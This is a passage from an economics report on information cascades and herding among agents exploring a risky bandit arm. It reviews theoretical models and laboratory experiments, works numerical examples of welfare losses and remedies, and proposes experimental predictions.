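The same is true of longer chains. An agent who has had a success never follows the others to the safe arm, so if she stops on her stopping date, the others always learn that she has had only failures. Agents can follow each other blindly only if their own good results might be misleading. This happens in very large groups in Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's exit game. Almost all the agents who have seen the first wave of departures in that game are in an information cascade in the strict sense, although they are almost always right.

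Agents who move repeatedly can also try to control when a chain starts, as the sceptic in Narayanan's third example does by hiding her failures. Nobody in the classic models has this motive, because each agent moves only once. Ann's choice affects everyone after her, but she cannot benefit from what they reveal.

### Long-lived agents with one signal each

Unlike Ann, Bob and Carol, agents in cascade equilibria act repeatedly and have to explore to get their evidence. Other models have agents who act repeatedly but don't have to explore, which helps to separate the effects of the two features.

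*Strategic Observational Learning* (Migrow, 2022) studies two agents who each receive one signal at the start and then repeatedly choose between −1 and +1. They want to match the sign of an unknown number, and they see each other's choices but not their payoffs.

Suppose the unknown number is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each signal equals that number plus independent noise of variance 1. The best choice given both signals is then the sign of their sum. Suppose one agent's signal is 1.0 and the other's is −0.4.

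1. At first each follows her own signal, so they choose +1 and −1.
2. Each now knows the sign of the other's signal but not its size. It is best to switch if one's own signal is less than about 0.84 in size, and to stay otherwise. The second agent switches and the first stays.
3. Both now choose +1, which is correct because the signals add up to 0.6, and they never change again.

In this account both agents do what looks best at the time. Migrow proves that this is an equilibrium however patient they are, provided that the prior and the signals are symmetric around zero. The agent who would lose least by making a worse choice now to learn more later is the one who is nearly indifferent, with a signal of about 0.84. If the other agent switches, she knows that his signal is smaller than hers, and if he stays, she knows that it is larger. Either way she learns which choice is right, whatever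 she does in that period, so she has nothing to gain from a worse choice.

That argument does not apply to a bandit, where an agent who plays safe gives up a result of her own and may also change what the other agent reveals. Even without a bandit, the argument depends on the symmetry. Migrow shows that without it, no equilibrium of the infinite game has both agents always choosing what looks best at the time, because some agents could give up very little in the second period and learn something useful later.

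Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (journal version 2015), extend the question to large groups in which each agent sees only her neighbours. Narayanan calls this the paper in the herding literature closest to his own. The agents in Mossel, Sly and Tamuz's model are forward-looking, receive one signal each and never see their payoffs. One example is parents who decide every night whether to lay their baby on its back or its stomach, and can see what other parents do but not how the position affects the child's health.

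Mossel and colleagues call a network egalitarian if nobody observes more than a fixed number d of others and, whenever one agent observes another, a chain of at most L links leads back from the second to the first. In any equilibrium on a connected network of this kind, the probability that all agents eventually choose correctly approaches 1 as the network grows. This holds even if the signals are bounded, which would allow permanent mistakes if agents each acted once, in sequence. The result requires signals that leave no chance of an exact tie.

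On a grid where everyone sees four neighbours, all agents end up choosing the same action. Some pairs of agents are so far apart that no information could have passed between them by the time both have almost certainly settled. Their choices have nothing in common except the state of the world, so they are independent given that state. Two independent choices can agree so reliably only if each is almost certain in advance, and since the signals are informative, the almost certain choice is the right one.

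The argument fails if a few agents have too much influence. In the "royal family" network, everybody watches the same small group, whose first actions are so informative that the public ignores its own signals. This is an information cascade among agents who live forever. If there are five royals and each signal is right with probability 0.7, all five royals have wrong signals with probability 0.0024, however large the public is.

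Another of Mossel and colleagues' networks, the "mad king", has an equilibrium that depends on a threat like the one behind many cascade equilibria. The people see only the king, who has better sources than they do. They all choose action 0 at first, whatever their signals, because if any of them chose 1, the king would choose 1 forever and they could learn nothing more from him. Their actions therefore don't reveal their signals, and with some fixed probability the whole population ends up wrong. If the agents were impatient enough, the threat would not matter to them and they would learn correctly with high probability. Mossel and colleagues could not establish whether the threat is credible, and suspect the king would have no reason to carry it out.

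### Long-lived agents whose signals keep coming

In *Rational Groupthink* (2014; journal version 2021), Harel, Mossel and colleagues give every agent a new private signal in each period, whatever she does, so she has no reason to explore. Agents are short-sighted and see each other's past actions.

Everyone eventually learns the truth, but a larger group learns hardly any faster. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size whose members see only each other's actions is wrong more often in the long run than four agents who share their signals.

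Harel and colleagues trace this to a wrong consensus that forms by chance in the first few periods. Each agent takes the others' agreement as strong evidence and needs even stronger private evidence to act differently. If the consensus lasts a long time, every agent's own signals will almost certainly have come to favour the right action, yet nobody switches to it. This does not happen when each person acts only once, because many of them really do have misleading signals.

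Harel and colleagues also consider ever larger groups whose individual signals become weaker, so that the total new information per period stays the same. As the groups grow, the probability that everyone sticks with the first period's majority choice for any fixed number of periods approaches 1. In their example, that majority is right at most 84% of the time.

The agents in the running example are in a slightly similar position at date 5 if all their pulls have failed. Each has four failures and keeps pulling, although both would stop if they knew about all eight. But neither becomes wrongly confident because the other keeps pulling, and their moves at date 6 reveal all the evidence at once. With the same threat against early switching, ten agents could also each make five pulls and reveal the results at date 6. They would all abandon a good arm only if all fifty pulls had failed, which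 has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Adding agents therefore helps far more here than under groupthink, because one move can reveal everything useful that an agent knows.

Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, show that learning is slow however patient the agents are, in any network where a chain of observation connects every agent to every other. They measure the speed of learning by how fast the probability of a mistake falls in the long run. If each signal is right 90% of the time, a thousand agents who see their neighbours' actions learn no faster than ten who share their signals, so at least 99% of the information is lost.

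The argument runs by contradiction. If agents learned very fast, their past actions would soon be much more informative than anyone's own signals. Each agent would then ignore her signals, so her actions would no longer add any information, and the agents could not have been learning so fast. Patience does not help in the end, because an agent who is nearly sure of the truth loses more by choosing the wrong action than she could gain from anything that choice led others to reveal.

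In both of these models, private signals keep arriving even while everyone makes the wrong choice, and these signals eventually correct the mistake. An agent playing the safe arm receives no such signals, so two agents who have abandoned a good arm will never learn that it was good, even though they have shared everything they knew.

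## What herding onto the safe option costs

Two agents who abandon a good arm never learn that it was good, because the safe arm gives them no new evidence about it. In the cascade equilibrium of the running example with five pulls each, their belief that the risky arm is good stays at 0.097, so about one in ten of the pairs who stop have abandoned a good arm.

The agents could make this mistake rarer by exploring for longer, but they would then lose more on bad arms. To compare the two, take as a benchmark someone who knows the arm's quality from the start. She earns pE1 per period on average, or 0.5 in the running example. Agents who have to find out fall short of this in three ways. If each of two agents makes k pulls and both reveal their results in the next period, each agent's losses are:

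- **Abandoning a good arm for ever:** pE1 δ^k (1−π)^(2k)
- **Pulling a bad arm:** (1−p)E0 (1−δ^k)
- **Learning late of the other's success:** pE1 (1−δ)δ^k (1−π)^k [1−(1−π)^k]

The last loss comes from the one period that an unlucky agent spends at the safe arm before she can join a successful agent. Exploring a good arm causes no loss by this measure, because each pull earns E1 on average even if the agent is still unsure whether the arm is good.

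### The three losses in the running example

The table gives the loss per agent per period. The row for public payoffs averages the two agents' losses in the equilibrium described earlier, where each agent pulls twice and one makes a fifth pull.

| Arrangement | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Loss from abandoning it | Loss from pulling a bad arm | Loss from late news | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
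| Each explores alone | 0.328 | 0.0967 | 0.2048 | 0 | 0.1985 |
| Public payoffs, equilibrium | 0.328 | 0.1261 | 0.1152 | 0.0017 | 0.2570 |
| Cascade, three pulls each | 0.262 | 0.0956 | 0.1355 | 0.0091 | 0.2598 |
| Cascade, four pulls each | 0.168 | 0.0550 | 0.1720 | 0.0079 | 0.2651 |
| Cascade, five pulls each | 0.107 | 0.0317 | 0.2048 | 0.0065 | 0.2570 |
| Cascade, eight pulls each | 0.028 | 0.0061 | 0.2848 | 0.0030 | 0.2062 |
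| Planner, four joint rounds | 0.168 | 0.0550 | 0.1720 | 0 | 0.2730 |

Public payoffs and the five-pull cascade have the same value, but more than half of the loss with public payoffs comes from abandoning good arms, while 84% of the loss in the cascade comes from pulling bad ones.

The five-pull cascade is worth 0.0160 less than the planner's outcome. The extra round of pulls accounts for 0.0095 of this loss, and late news of successes accounts for the other 0.0065. With eight pulls each, the extra rounds reduce the value by 0.0638 and late news by only 0.0030. The losses in these cascades therefore come from extra pulls and late news, and the agents abandon good arms less often than the planner would.

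The surplus pulls also result from missing information, because neither agent can see the other's failures. In the five-pull cascade, hiding failures therefore does somewhat more harm than hiding successes.

Narayanan's conjecture that cascade equilibria are better for the agents than other equilibria is still unproved, and a proof would have to specify which cascades it covers. Under the weak definition of equilibrium, the two agents in the running example can each make from three to eight pulls before a common stopping date. (Two each is too few, since four failures leave the belief at 0.291 and either agent would then want to continue.) As the number of pulls increases from three to eight, the value rises from 0.2598 to 0.2651 and then falls to 0.2062. The last figure is close to the lowest value possible in any equilibrium, because an agent can always get 0.1985 by ignoring the other.

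The comparison with public payoffs also depends on which equilibrium the agents play. If their choices depend only on their shared belief, one symmetric equilibrium is worth about 0.245 to each agent, because they sometimes wait for each other to pull.

Surplus pulls matter more in larger groups. Ten agents who each make five pulls almost never abandon a good arm, but if the arm is bad, they pull it fifty times between them. Each agent gets 0.286, while a planner could give each more than 0.40. Stopping after one pull each would also be a cascade equilibrium under the weak definition, and would give each agent 0.371.

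### When the agents give up too soon

A planner tolerates more failures than a lone agent would. The odds at the single-agent cutoff, divided by the odds at the planner's cutoff for two agents, are

[(1−δ) + 2δπ] / [(1−δ) + δπ],

which is always between 1 and 2. Each failure multiplies the odds by 1−π, so in the running example the planner's cutoff is about 2.2 failures below the single-agent cutoff. This distance is the same for every prior.

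In the cascade where each agent makes as many pulls as she would alone, two agents make twice as many pulls as one. The more optimistic they are at the start, the more pulls the second agent adds. The pair can therefore stop too early only if a lone agent would make very few pulls, which means the prior is not far above the single-agent cutoff.

With a prior of 0.3 and the other values unchanged, a lone agent would pull once. A cascade in which each agent pulls once is worth 0.0529 to each agent. A planner would want a second round, which would raise the value to 0.0675. Most of the difference, 0.0103, comes from stopping a round too early, and the other 0.0043 comes from late news.

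When successes are rare and agents are patient, herding can lose them most of the payoff they would get under a planner. With π at 0.02, δ at 0.99, equal stakes and a prior of 0.252, a lone agent would again pull only once, but the planner would choose 26 pulls. Agents in the one-pull cascade abandon a good arm 96% of the time, compared with 59% under the planner, and each gets 0.005 instead of 0.030.

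In both examples, longer cascades are also equilibria if the agents would react to an early switch by pulling forever. With the second set of values, each agent could make 13 pulls, which would be worth 0.029. So whether the agents give up too soon depends on which stopping date they expect.

Renault and colleagues show that if the prior is below the single-agent cutoff, nobody explores in any pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs. An agent can bluff only after she has pulled at least once, so bluffing cannot make the first pull worthwhile. With a prior of 0.22 and the other values of the running example, a planner would have both agents pull once, which would be worth 0.015 per period to each. In the equilibrium neither agent pulls, so they never find out when the arm is good.

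### How much the distant future counts

These comparisons use the agents' own discount factor of 0.9, which gives little weight to losses far in the future. A permanent mistake looks worse to someone more patient, such as a public authority that also cares about people who will face the same choice later.

If the agents behave as before but an observer values the results with a discount factor of 0.99, the ranking of the cascades reverses. The cascade with eight pulls each is worth 0.448, the one with five 0.423 and the one with four 0.399. The value of the equilibrium with public payoffs falls to 0.328. Agents stop pulling a bad arm after a few periods, but they keep losing 1 per period if they abandon a good one.

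Computer scientists often leave out discounting and measure regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm. If there is any fixed chance that everyone settles on the wrong arm for good, expected regret grows in proportion to time. Even a rare permanent mistake therefore eventually adds more expected regret than any finite amount of exploration.

### Short-sighted agents who see everything

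*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) applies this measure to customers who read online reviews. The customers arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between two products of unknown quality. Unlike the agents in a cascade equilibrium, they see every earlier choice and its result. They have no private information, and none tries a product for the benefit of later customers.

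Customers who share a correct prior can still settle on the worse product for good. Suppose that under this prior, the first product pleases 60% of buyers on average and the second pleases 50%. With probability at least 0.1, nobody ever tries the second product, even though it may be better.

The proof tracks the expected gap between the two products as reviews come in. The gap starts at 0.1, and new reviews leave it unchanged on average. A customer first tries the second product only when the gap has fallen to zero or below, so histories in which someone tries it add nothing positive to the average. The histories in which nobody tries it must therefore contribute at least 0.1. Since the gap can never exceed 1, the probability that nobody tries the second product is at least 0.1.

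Early reviews reduce the danger only slowly. If both products start with the same number of reviews and are close in quality, the lower bound on the chance of failure falls with the square root of that number, so four times as many reviews only halve the bound. Pessimistic customers do no better. A small share of optimists, who judge each product by the top of the range its reviews allow, can greatly reduce the loss. They keep trying products with few reviews, and everyone else can read their reviews.

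Short-sighted agents would also do badly in the running example. If two of them saw each other's results and pulled when indifferent, they would pull once each and stop if both pulls failed. They would abandon a good arm 64% of the time. By the agents' usual measure with δ at 0.9, this behavior is worth 0.162 to each, less than a patient agent gets alone. Hiding their payoffs from each other would lower the value only to 0.155, so most of the loss comes from short-sightedness.

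Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether giving each person several choices in a row helps. Someone with choices left may try the option that looks worse, because she can keep using it if it turns out well. But after enough bad results, even success in every remaining choice would not make it look better than the other option, so nobody tries it again. For any fixed number of choices per person, the agents therefore miss the better option with positive probability, and expected regret again grows in proportion to time. The proven lower bound on this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of choices rises, but the true rate is unknown.

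Suppose, with the payoffs of the running example, people arrive one after another, see all earlier results, and each have ten choices and no discounting. A new arrival makes her first pull if her belief is above 0.263, the same cutoff as for a lone agent with δ = 0.9. If every pull fails, the first person stops after four pulls and the second after one. Nobody after them pulls at all, so the line abandons a good arm with probability 0.328, however many people join it.

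Banihashem and colleagues call full observation of past results "crucial" to their proof, so their theorems do not carry over to settings where payoffs are hidden. The case where people see only part of the history remains an open question, even if each person makes only one choice.

They also write that such failures cannot happen among agents who live forever, since each could eventually find the best arm alone. That argument requires agents patient enough to keep searching, and a lone agent in the running example is not that patient.

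### Remedies

A remedy has to suit the loss that it is meant to reduce. The table compares several for two agents in the running example.

| Remedy | Value per agent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every result at once | 0.257 on average, or less if the agents wait for each other | Visible payoffs |
| Stop after four pulls instead of five | 0.265 | A shared stopping date and the threat to pull forever |
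| Report results after four joint rounds | 0.273 | Trust in announcements, or proof of success |
| Share results only with those who explore | 0.273 | Provable results, and choices that outsiders cannot see |
| Pay agents to explore | Up to 0.273, before the cost of the payments | Someone to fund the payments and check the pulls |

Publishing results prevents surplus pulls, but it brings back free riding. It also does little for short-sighted agents such as the review readers above, who already see everything. A platform cannot avoid free riding by publishing only successes as they happen, because agents who knew this policy would infer a failure from silence after a pull.

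In the bandit game, where the agents do not compete for a prize, hiding payoffs never reduces exploration. Competition can change this. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*, find that rivalry between researchers reduces experimentation. They also find that public results can lead to more experimentation and higher welfare than private ones when it is very uncertain whether a breakthrough is possible.

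Heidhues and colleagues showed that delayed reporting can achieve the planner's outcome. In the running example, about half of the gain over the five-pull cascade comes from choosing the right date. Moving from five pulls to four adds 0.0080 to each agent's value even if the agents reveal their results only through their moves, and talking adds another 0.0079. With eight pulls each, choosing a better date would add far more value than talking.

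Information can also serve as a reward. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a scheme for long-lived agents who cannot pay each other or sign contracts. In each period, every member of the group is meant to follow a common plan and then prove to the others which arm she chose. Only those who followed the plan exchange results. The proof must come before the exchange, because otherwise an agent could play the arm that looked best to her, collect everyone else's results and leave.

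Each agent stays in the group as long as she expects to do better there than by exploring alone. Barnea and colleagues prove that following the scheme is a Nash equilibrium. With suitable plans, the upper bound on each agent's regret falls in proportion to the number of agents, as it would if they cooperated fully.

The same idea would work for the planner's last joint round in the running example. After six shared failures, pulling once more and exchanging results is worth 0.009 to each agent. An agent who skipped the pull and learned nothing further would get 0, so she pulls. But if she could still see the other agent's next move, waiting to see whether the other continued would be worth 0.034, so she would wait. In Barnea and colleagues' model, agents see each other's choices only if they share them. Neighbours who can see who enters a restaurant cannot exclude anyone in this way.

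Payments can make up for the missing incentive to explore, and so can having a single owner buy all the payoff streams. If results are public and the other agent is sure to pull in that last joint round, an agent would need a payment of about 0.29 to pull as well instead of watching, compared with the 1 she loses by pulling a bad arm. In the cascades with five or more pulls each, agents already explore too much by their own standards, so paying them to explore further would only add to the excess. If payoffs are hidden, the funder cannot tell an agent who is still exploring from one who has already succeeded, and has to pay both.

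## Laboratory evidence on herding and shared exploration

The theory of cascade equilibria assumes that people can work out what others' choices reveal, and that they act on it. Experimenters have tested parts of this assumption in herding games, where each person chooses once, and in shared bandit games, where everyone sees the payoffs.

### Whether people follow others when they should

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the herding model into a guessing game. Each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns, then publicly guessed which urn it came from, knowing all the earlier guesses and earning money if correct. If the first guesses agreed, later participants did best to repeat them, whatever they had drawn themselves. Such cascades formed in most of the periods in which they were possible.

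Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments on social learning games and estimated which choice was better in each situation, given how participants had behaved. When following others was better than following their own signal, participants earned only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so.

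In a comment on that paper, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) trace part of this result to how Weizsäcker estimated payoffs. The participants knew how reliable the signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated the reliability from the data, and estimates from small samples can be inaccurate. In four treatments his estimates implied that even the first person in line should go against her own signal.

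Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values instead, with largely the same data (30,683 decisions by 2,948 people). They found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's estimate of 44%. Participants also earned 87% of what the right choice would have paid. That figure slightly overstates how well they chose, because tossing a coin would earn 77% of the maximum where the right choice wins 65% of the time. Participants were still somewhat reluctant to follow others, and needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 to do so. In a single later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found almost no such reluctance.

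People can also follow others too readily. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade copied other people's mistakes instead of using their own signals.

Even a mild reluctance to weigh failures inferred from another agent's actions as heavily as one's own could break a chain of stops in a cascade equilibrium. In the earlier example with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the optimist stops at date 5 because she infers three failures from the sceptic's switch. If she gives those failures less than 81% of the weight she gives her own, her belief stays above the single-agent cutoff and she pulls again.

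### Who explores when everyone sees the results

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) had 52 people play twenty rounds of a two-period game in pairs. The risky option was three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, and each red ball paid $5. The safe option paid $4, $8 or $12, depending on the player, and each player knew both players' safe payoffs. Both players saw the results of all first-period draws before choosing again.

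A player offered $4 should draw in the first period whatever her partner does, and a player offered $12 never should. Each pair had one $4 or $12 player and one player offered $8, whose best choice depends on her partner's offer. If all shares of red balls are equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so an $8 player gives up 50 cents by drawing. If her partner is a $12 player, who will produce no information, drawing still raises her expected total by 75 cents. If her partner is a $4 player, drawing lowers her expected total by 36 cents, because she could have learned by watching her partner without giving up the 50 cents.

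| Player | Partner | Predicted to draw first | Actually drew first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Always | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | Never | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | Always | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | Never | 2% |

When only one member of a pair drew in the first period, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time. But this figure is weak evidence of strategic thinking. The $4 and $12 players rarely made mistakes, so even if every $8 player had decided by coin toss, the predicted player would have been the one to draw about 95% of the time or more.

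The choices of the $8 players are better evidence. They drew about twice as often when their partner was not going to, so they took the partner into account. But they made more mistakes when mistakes cost more. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players undervalue information, though they value it enough to behave strategically. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), also finds too little exploration and attributes it partly to errors in decision-making.

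Players also tended to repeat their earlier choices. With the results held constant, someone who had drawn in the first period was about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second. Among $4 players who had seen results bad enough that they should stop, 38% drew again.

In a different setting, people seemed to value information more. Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information*, had 83 people choose individually between a fixed payoff and a fluctuating one. Some could always see the fluctuating payoff, and others saw it only while they were choosing it. The second group chose it more often, although the forecasting models considered in the paper predicted the opposite.

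### Taking turns in longer games

When Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) wrote *Bandits in the lab*, they knew of only one earlier experiment on bandits with strategic interaction, by Boyce and colleagues. Hoelzemann and Klein tested the exponential bandit model with 100 participants in Sydney, who each played six games in groups of two or three. The safe option paid 10 points a second. The risky option was equally likely to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, on average once every 100 seconds of use, and a bad one paid nothing. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

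Group members could see each other's choices and payoffs. In half the groups, all members had the same risky option. In the other half, each member's option was good or bad independently of the others', so members could learn nothing about their own option by watching the others.

| | Pairs, same option | Pairs, independent options | Threes, same option | Threes, independent options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
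| Share of time spent exploring | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where free riding pays | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who followed a simple cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average points per game | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

People with a shared option see more failures per minute, so they should become pessimistic sooner even if nobody free rides. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore also compared the groups at equal beliefs, just above the single-agent cutoff, and found that the gap in exploration was about as large. However, groups with a shared option also explored less at higher beliefs, where everyone should explore. Pairs were the only groups in which the gap was significantly wider at beliefs where players gain by free riding.

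In the best equilibrium of this game, all members explore until their shared belief reaches the single-agent cutoff and then stop. Participants instead switched back and forth, often with one person exploring while the others waited, which looks more like the equilibria in which players take turns. Participants had little financial reason to prefer the best equilibrium, because in pairs it is worth only about 10 points (10 Australian cents) more per person than taking turns.

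When participants' beliefs fell below the single-agent cutoff, where nobody should explore, they still explored between 33% and 76% of the time, depending on the game and the group. Only two of the six games lasted long enough for this comparison. Participants also had to keep exploring for their beliefs to fall that low, so the most persistent are probably overrepresented.

*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) extends this kind of test to teams whose members benefit from each other's payoffs as well as from the information, which gives them a second reason to leave exploration to others.

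### Visible choices and hidden payoffs

None of these experiments tests a cascade equilibrium. In the herding games people do not choose repeatedly, and in the shared bandit games they can see each other's results.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, ran an online experiment that comes closer to the conditions this report considers. In it, 185 people chose repeatedly between safe and risky options on their own, and 400 did so in groups of two to eight. Group members could see what the others chose but not what they earned. In three of the four tasks, taking risks paid better on average.

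People who learn by trial and error often drop a risky option after a few bad results and so never find out that they were unlucky. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier fitted a learning model to participants' choices and found in simulations that copying reduced this problem, although it might be expected to spread the mistake. Where risk paid off, groups took more risks than people on their own.

In the fitted model, copying has a weight of about 10%, and people copy common choices more than proportionately. If someone who has had bad luck would choose the risky option 10% of the time on her own, and two of the five others in her group still choose it, copying raises her rate to about 12.5%. The increase is small, but each extra try gives her another chance to discover that the option is good.

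The model does not include the reasoning behind a cascade equilibrium. A person in the model who sees someone switch to the safe option becomes more likely to switch too, but she does not infer that the other person has had only failures. The risky payoffs in the basic task also vary around an average, so no single result proves that the option is good. Unlike in Narayanan's game, one person's persistence therefore cannot prove to everyone else that the option is good.

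### Predictions that could separate the explanations

An experiment could use the running example. The players in each pair would see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs, and a 10% chance of the game ending after each period would replace discounting. The table shows what to expect if they play the cascade with five pulls each, take turns free riding, or imitate each other.

| What to observe | Cascade | Taking turns | Imitation |
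|---|---|---|---|
| First switches by people with only failures | Together, at date 6 | At different dates, often early | Close together, but at no fixed date |
| Response to a partner's pull | None before date 6, then a lasting return to the risky arm | More likely to play safe | More likely to pull, at any date |
| Response to a partner's switch after having a success | Keeps pulling | Keeps pulling | Sometimes switches too |

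Simultaneous stopping alone would not identify a cascade, because two people who ignored each other would also stop at the same time, after five failures each. The experiment would need a control group with independent arms, like the one Hoelzemann and Klein used.

The return to the risky arm is a sharper test, because someone who ignored her partner would never return. Observing it requires a game in which exactly one person has succeeded by date 6. This happens in 22% of games, but only about 12% of all games meet this condition and last until date 7, so the experiment would need many rounds.

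Mistakes would make the return less certain. Suppose that people with only failures overstay 38% of the time, the rate at which the $4 players in Boyce and colleagues' experiment drew again when they should have stopped. Someone with five failures who sees her partner pull at date 6 should then believe that the arm is good with probability 0.41 instead of 1. This probability is still above the single-agent cutoff of 0.263, so she should come back, but she might leave again after more failures.

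A second comparison would vary whether agents can see each other's payoffs. If the risky arm is bad, a pair should pull it about five times in total when payoffs are public and ten times in this cascade.

The experimenter could also ask people what they believe after an unexpected move. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited participants' beliefs in a herding game because one cannot tell from choices alone whether people are ignoring their own signals. In the bandit game, it would be useful to ask after a partner switches at date 5, one period early. A person with five failures of her own would otherwise believe that the arm is good with probability 0.247. If she reads the early switch as a sign of failure, her belief should fall to 0.118. The five-pull cascade depends on her instead becoming certain that the arm is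 good.
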